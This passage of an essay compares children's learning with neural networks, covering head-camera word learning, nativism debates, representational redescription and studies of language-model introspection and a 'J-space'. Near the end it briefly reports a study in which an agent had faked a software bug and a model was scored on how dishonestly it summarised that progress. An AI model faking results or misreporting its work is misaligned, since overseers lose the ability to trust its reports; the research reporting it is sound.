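where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*, and *τ* is a constant, set at 0.07 in later versions. Suppose the right utterance has a similarity of 0.5 and the only alternative 0.4. The network then gives the right one a probability of 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. If training changes the similarities to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss falls to 0.01. A matching loss does the same for each utterance.

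The test resembled one that psychologists use with toddlers. The network was given a word and four frames and had to choose the frame that matched the word. Across 22 categories, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, add that CLIP, a general image-and-text model with far more training data, scored only 66.7%, partly because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in these videos.

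The network learned its visual features in an earlier round of training on the child's video, without speech, and most of the image network then stayed fixed. This resembles children's development in one respect, since infants also sort objects before they can name them. The result is therefore mainly about attaching words to distinctions that the network could already draw.

### What later studies found

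Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe all 500 hours of recordings, which gave them 266,000 utterances. They then trained new versions of the network on different parts of the data:

| Training data from child S | Accuracy on the 22 categories |
|---|---|
| The original videos, transcribed by people | 61.6% |
| The original videos, transcribed by software | 56.9% |
| Only other videos | 57.1% |
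| All the videos, about 3.5 times the original data | 63.2% |

The third result matters most because it shows that the network had not just memorised the videos used to make the test. But the other videos came from the same child's surroundings. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reports that the original model did relatively badly on pictures of objects against a white background, even for categories in its training data. The network's concepts therefore seem rather limited, because it recognises objects mainly in the surroundings where that child saw them.

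Vong and Lake also trained separate networks for each child and tested them on 41 categories. Accuracy was 51% for child S, 49% for child Y and 43% for child A. They suspect that child A's network did worse because the parents in those recordings often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see. Using a more powerful language network made little difference.

Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, tackled a similar problem: the thing an adult names may be missing from the frame or lost in clutter. They designed a network to look for objects first and then match them with words. It beat the original model by 2.6 percentage points on a test with the same child's recordings. So a built-in preference for objects, which is close to something Carey considers innate, helps, but the gain is modest and the original network learned many words without it.

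### Words, actions and teaching

Children and large language models differ most clearly in how much language they receive. Vong and Lake put the amount at millions of words for young children and billions or even trillions for the models. The BabyLM challenge, a competition for training language models on child-sized data, limits the data to between 10 million and 100 million words. The Pythia models each trained on about 300 billion tokens, at least 3,000 times the BabyLM limits, though a token is often shorter than a word.

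Networks can still learn a fair amount from less data. Vong and Lake cite work in which networks learned some grammar and word meanings from collections of speech to children, and also from a single child's data. These results show that such knowledge doesn't always require billions of words, but not that networks use small amounts of data as efficiently as children do. Vong and Lake's models could also go through their recordings up to 100 times, whereas a child experiences each moment once.

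Children also act, which the head-camera networks can't do. A toddler can pick up a ball, turn it over and see what happens when she lets go. The network receives only still frames of what the child chose to look at. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) adds video clips and sequences of pictures and speech to the training data, but its model still can't affect its input.

Adults also teach children. They supply the count list that makes Carey's bootstrapping possible, and they can choose examples that expose a mistake. For example, many children insist that a single grain of rice weighs nothing, and a teacher can point out that 50 grains clearly weigh something. The timing of teaching matters too. Training on the idea that each number has a next one helped children who could already count out any number, but not those who couldn't, even when both groups had started out knowing equally little about that idea.

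Children and networks clearly differ in these ways, but how much each difference contributes is less certain, because the head-camera studies changed the amount of data, the kind of data and the learner's ability to act together. Large language models can also learn from feedback on their own actions after their initial training, so the difference in ability to act is partly one of degree.

### How much must be built in?

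The larger dispute is whether children also need innate concepts. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) argues that deep learning supports a moderate form of empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. The moderate form holds that a mind needs general abilities for learning abstract ideas, but not innate theories or concepts.

Buckner thinks that critics often attack a cruder view. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, describes thinking as a function of four things:

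cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

where *a* is the learner's algorithms, *r* its formats for representing things, *k* its innate knowledge and *e* its experience. According to Marcus, an empiricist sets *r* and *k* to zero, keeps *a* to a minimum and leaves everything else to experience. Buckner answers that almost no empiricist has believed this. Even the strictest behaviourists assumed innate needs, senses, reflexes and habits of attention. A completely structureless mind would learn no more from experience than a slab of stone.

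AlphaZero's developers described it as starting from a blank slate, but they gave it the rules of chess and a search procedure. In Marcus's terms, its innate knowledge (*k*) was small but its innate algorithms (*a*) were not. Buckner would count this as a success for moderate empiricism, while a nativist could reply that the rules already specify the objects and how they can move, which is much of what Carey thinks infants need.

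Deep learning makes moderate empiricism more plausible, because it has produced abstract distinctions that many people thought a learner would need from the start. It is weaker evidence about how children learn. A network may learn from experience something that evolution built into people, just as a person can memorise a route that a migrating bird knows by instinct. Buckner proposes building some systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general learning abilities, then seeing which are more successful or more like people. Likeness to people is the better measure for the question about children. Both kinds of system would need the same amount of experience, about as much as a child gets, and the most revealing test might be whether either would recite "two" for months before learning what it means, as children do.

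## From skill to knowledge that can be reported

Children can often count out toys correctly before they can use counting to answer other questions about number. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought such gaps were a normal part of development. Her account starts with a skill that already works, rather than with memorised words as Carey's does. The child then recodes the skill into a form that can be used for other things, a process Karmiloff-Smith called representational redescription.

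### Reworking what already works

Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, repeats her example of learning a piece of music. Someone who has just mastered a piece can play it from beginning to end, perhaps louder or softer throughout, but can't do much else with it. Later they can start in the middle, stress particular notes and improvise, even if they play the piece as written no better than before.

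Karmiloff-Smith distinguished four levels. The ages are approximate and come from several of the skills she studied:

| Level | Age | What the learner can do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (I) | 3 to 4 | Carry out the skill, but not use its parts for anything else |
| Explicit 1 (E1) | 5 | Use the parts in other tasks, without being aware of them |
| Explicit 2 and 3 (E2, E3) | 6 to 7 | Think about the knowledge consciously (E2) and put it into words (E3) |

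Each recoding drops some detail, but the learner keeps the earlier version, so a pianist who can discuss a piece can still play it without thinking. The levels apply to each skill separately, so a seven-year-old might be able to explain how she draws a house but not how she rides a bicycle.

Karmiloff-Smith's most distinctive claim was that success prompts the change. *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) describes one of her examples, from French, where "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children use the phrase correctly for both. Some then mistakenly start saying "un de mouchoir" when they mean exactly one, and later go back to "un mouchoir". They end up sounding the same as they did at first, but she thought that by then they had connected the two meanings and could plan how to refer to things over a whole story.

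It's hard to see how correction could cause this, since the children were right before the change and wrong after it, though they may get some feedback from listeners who think they mean "a" when they mean "one". Networks trained on modular addition also reorganise after fitting their training data, but they use the new code for the same task as the old one. Redescription is supposed to make knowledge available for other tasks, which would turn a representation into a concept.

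### Drawing a man that does not exist

The best-known evidence comes from a drawing study that Karmiloff-Smith published in 1990. She asked children between about 4 and 10 to draw a man and a house, which they could do easily, and then a man and a house "that does not exist". Nearly all of them changed something, but the kind of change depended on age:

| Change to the usual drawing | About 4 to 6 | About 8 to 10 |
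|---|---|---|
| Giving a part, or the whole thing, an odd shape or size | Common | Common |
| Leaving something out | Common, usually a part they draw late | Common, including parts they draw early |
| Adding extra parts, such as a second head | Rare | Common |
| Moving parts to the wrong place | Rare | Common |
| Borrowing parts from something else, such as wings for a house | Rare | Common |

Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the younger children had a drawing routine that they could only run in order. They could distort what it produced or stop it early, but they couldn't change the sequence partway through. When she asked some five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads, they tended to draw a second body to go with the second head.

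Later studies found more flexibility than this. In 1997, Zhi, Thomas and Robinson showed three- and four-year-olds a picture of a two-headed man, and many could then draw one. These children can't have been limited to a fixed routine, so perhaps the younger children in the original study hadn't thought of such a change. In 2003, Barlow and colleagues found little connection between how rigidly children kept to one drawing order and how well they could alter the drawing. Both results are evidence against a fixed routine, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that children gain access to the parts of a skill after learning it.

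Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, offers another explanation of the same drawings that involves no recoding, using an imaginary child called Paloma. Paloma had concepts of heads, arms and legs before she could draw a person, and she used them to put her drawing routine together. With practice, the routine became automatic. Later she learned to use her old concept of a leg to find the part of the routine that draws legs, so she could leave one out. Later still, she could swap the arm and the leg in her mind and then adjust the routine to match.

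Paloma ends up as flexible as Karmiloff-Smith's older children, but she has gained new ways of using her representations rather than new representations. Abrahamsen sees a difficulty with this account. Such general abilities should help with every skill at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill follows its own timetable. Abrahamsen replies that the ages for different skills look rather similar. Both accounts predict the drawings, so the drawings can't show which is right.

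### In the system but not available to it

Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied the idea to neural networks in their 1993 paper "The Cognizer's Innards". They argued that a trained network has knowledge *in* the system that isn't available *to* the system. NETtalk, for example, can use its distinction between vowels and consonants only to pronounce text. It can't count the vowels in a word, or apply the distinction to a second task without more training.

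Clark and Karmiloff-Smith accepted that networks were good models of the implicit level. In a passage McClelland quotes, they call implicit representations "the endpoint of learning" for a network and "the starting point" for a child.

They also suggested a remedy based on skeletonisation, a method of simplifying a trained network by removing the units that matter least:

relevance of a unit = error without the unit − error with it

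Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed keeping the original network and simplifying a copy. The original would keep performing the skill, while the copy could be a starting point for learning something new. Abrahamsen thought this was the most novel suggestion in their paper, but had tried a similar idea (copying whole networks without simplifying them) and couldn't think of two tasks for which it would clearly help.

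Daniel Dennett's reply in the same issue, "Learning and Labeling", suggested that a learner needs no special recoding mechanism if she has labels and the habit of using them. A child who has heard that the stove is hot may repeat "hot" to herself before she really understands it. She can then practise the word, attach it to other things and compare it with other words, using the same learning abilities she applies to everything else. Dennett's suggestion has held up well, since language models get a great many labels from their training text.

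### Networks that add their own units

Brook tested whether a network could redescribe its knowledge by growing. The tests used cascade-correlation, a method that starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time. Whenever the error stops falling, the program trains a candidate unit to follow whatever error is left, by maximising

*C* = Σ over outputs |Σ over examples (*v* − average *v*)(*e* − average *e*)|

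where *v* is the candidate's activity and *e* is the remaining error at an output. The program then adds the unit and freezes its incoming weights. Later units receive the original input and the activity of all earlier units, so they can build on what the network has already learned without overwriting it. This fits Karmiloff-Smith's idea that people keep the old version of a skill and build more abstract versions on top.

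One of Brook's networks learned the uses of French articles. The role its hidden units assigned to each article changed during training, and it made some errors that resembled children's. Another network learned to count short sequences and compare their sizes. Brook tested it for transfer, where learning one task makes another easier, and found some. But further tests with artificial grammars suggested that transfer depended on the tasks looking alike. Redescription, by contrast, should help most when two tasks share a structure but look different.

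Cascade-correlation also has the wrong trigger for redescription. It adds a unit because some error remains, so a network that had mastered its task would stop growing at the point where Karmiloff-Smith thought redescription begins.

McClelland, who helped develop the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith criticised, came to think the critics had a point. At a conference in 1987, he presented a network that learned to judge which side of a balance would go down, passing through much the same stages as children. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had dealt with the implicit part of the problem but left out the part she thought more important. In an appraisal more than thirty years later, he said that standard networks do seem unable to represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

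McClelland describes a possible way forward from his work with Andrew Lampinen, in which one network's activity sets the weights of a second network. The second network's knowledge of how to win a game is then available as a pattern of activity, which a third network can change. Lampinen trained the third network to turn winning strategies into losing ones for some games, and it could then do the same for other games. This answers part of the criticism, because another part of the system can now work on the knowledge. However, Lampinen designed the arrangement and chose what to transform. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, the learner does this without outside help, and McClelland thought in 2021 that no existing network could.

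### Asking a model about a planted concept

Unlike NETtalk, language models can answer questions about themselves. Their answers alone are poor evidence of what is happening inside the model, because the training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and a model can imitate those descriptions whatever its internal activity. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its answers changed too.

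Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, obtained a direction for a concept by recording the model's activity on two prompts that differed in one respect and subtracting one recording from the other. For example, subtracting the recording for ordinary text from the recording for text in capital letters gave a direction for "all caps". Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might have been planted in its activity and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the direction to the activity of one layer while the model read the question and answered it.

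In the all-caps trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with the best choice of layer and strength. When nothing had been planted, there were no false alarms in 100 trials. (That is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.)

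The absence of false alarms matters more than the low success rate. If the model were only acting out what people say about their thoughts, it should sometimes have reported a planted thought when there wasn't one. Other parts of its answers may still be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 also described the all-caps thought as "overly intense", which the experiment can't confirm.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. In its next reply, the model treated the word as an accident. But when Lindsey had also added a representation of the word to the model's internal activity before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. How the model judged the word therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

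Lindsey's definition of introspection also requires the model to represent the fact that it has a certain thought, not just put the thought into words. He designed the questions to make this likely but didn't show it directly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the planted-concept test on large open models and found that these could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it. The models tended to guess common words, such as "apple". Such detection gives a model real information about its internal state, but it falls well short of making a piece of knowledge available for other uses.

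The ability also seems to come from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*). According to Macar's summary, base models, which have been through only the first stage, don't have it at all. Base models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so exposure to people's descriptions of their thoughts can't be enough to produce the ability. Post-training might build it or bring out something that was already partly there. Detection improved by about 50% when the researchers removed directions linked to refusing requests, so a reluctance to answer had been hiding at least some of the ability.

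### The J-space

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's charge was about knowledge a network has acquired by itself, so a study from July 2026 bears on it more directly than work with planted concepts does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could put into words if a question called for it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares this part to planning a shopping trip, which we can describe, and the rest to adjusting our posture, which we mostly can't.

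Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect what the model writes, now or later:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

Here *h* is the model's activity, and *t*′ is the same position in the text as *t* or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects the model's general readiness to use a word rather than the effect of any one sentence. Combining *J* with the model's readout weights gives each word in its vocabulary a direction in each layer. The J-space consists of all the patterns that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

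The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the model's input nor its output. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contains "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The most relevant experiment concerns line length. Language models learn to break lines in the right place when they continue a text with a fixed width, which requires them to keep track of how many characters each line has. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks. They then swapped any number in the forties in the J-space for the corresponding number in the sixties:

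| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Response before the swap | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | Unchanged |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions in the text | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The results were similar across eleven passages. To break lines, the model uses the length of the line in a form that the J-space doesn't contain. When the model is asked for the length, the same information also appears in the J-space, and the model can then report it or use it for an unusual task such as finding the first letter of the number's name. This comes close to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith said networks couldn't do.

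The researchers chose J-space directions for their effect on words, so it is not surprising that these directions affect what a model reports. The small contribution from the rest of the model's activity is more surprising. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full pattern of activity for each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation. Replacing it with the inside part of another item's pattern put that other item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the outside part.

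The J-space also matters for reasoning. When the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each position, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions. But with the most extensive removal, the model's accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

### What the critics made of it

Anthropic published several outside responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Othello and modular addition networks. He reproduced the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and considers the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. As a possible explanation, he suggests that if many parts of a network produce and use the same concept, it is efficient for them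 all to use one direction for it, and the direction that leads to the word is an obvious choice.

Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are more cautious. They accept that models have a privileged set of representations that can be used for both reports and reasoning, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a single system. Each representation might have become accessible through a separate mechanism, and the lens would still pick them all out because they all lead to words.

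The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see close parallels with conscious access in people, but they mention an important limit. Earlier work at Anthropic found that when a model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with the method it used. In the line-length experiment, too, the model reports a number that its skill depends on but not how the skill works, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's older children could break the procedure itself into parts.

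### Redescription or a gift from human text?

The J-space has some of the properties that redescription should produce. The model holds the same information in two forms and keeps using the older one for the original skill. The newer form is simpler, because it reduces a pattern of activity to something like a word, and it works in tasks unrelated to line breaks.

Nobody has shown that the second form grew out of the first. Karmiloff-Smith described a lasting change that learners begin without prompting after they master a skill. In the line-length experiment, the number appears in the J-space only in response to a question. Gurnee and colleagues found that base models already have a J-space, but don't know when in training it forms or what causes a representation to enter it. Their results fit Abrahamsen's account of Paloma at least as well as Karmiloff-Smith's account. The model already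 has directions for the number words, as Paloma already had a concept of a leg, and it may have learned a general way to connect such directions with whatever a skill tracks.

The accessible form probably consists of words because the model learned from human text. A language model reads and writes only words in these experiments, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model that can also produce images might develop a visual part to its J-space. This doesn't mean the reports are mere imitation. A model can learn from text that people count characters, but not that this particular line has 46 of them. When the researchers changed the internal number, the model's answer changed too.

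The verbal form also affects what models do when nobody asks them to report anything. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a request to stop and reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer that request with ethical principles. They then tested the model without the request, in situations where an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it back to 0.22. This result is close to Dennett's picture, in which learning to talk about something changes how the learner deals with it, but further from Karmiloff-Smith's, because the researchers supplied the reflections.

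Current evidence suggests that at least some of what language models know is available to them, but it hasn't shown that they redescribe that knowledge. Saved checkpoints could help researchers test for redescription by showing when a model masters line breaks and when it can first answer new kinds of question about line length. If it mastered line breaks well before it could answer, and the ability to answer then appeared without any training text about counting characters, that would look a lot like redescription. If the ability depended on such text, Dennett's labels would be the better explanation.
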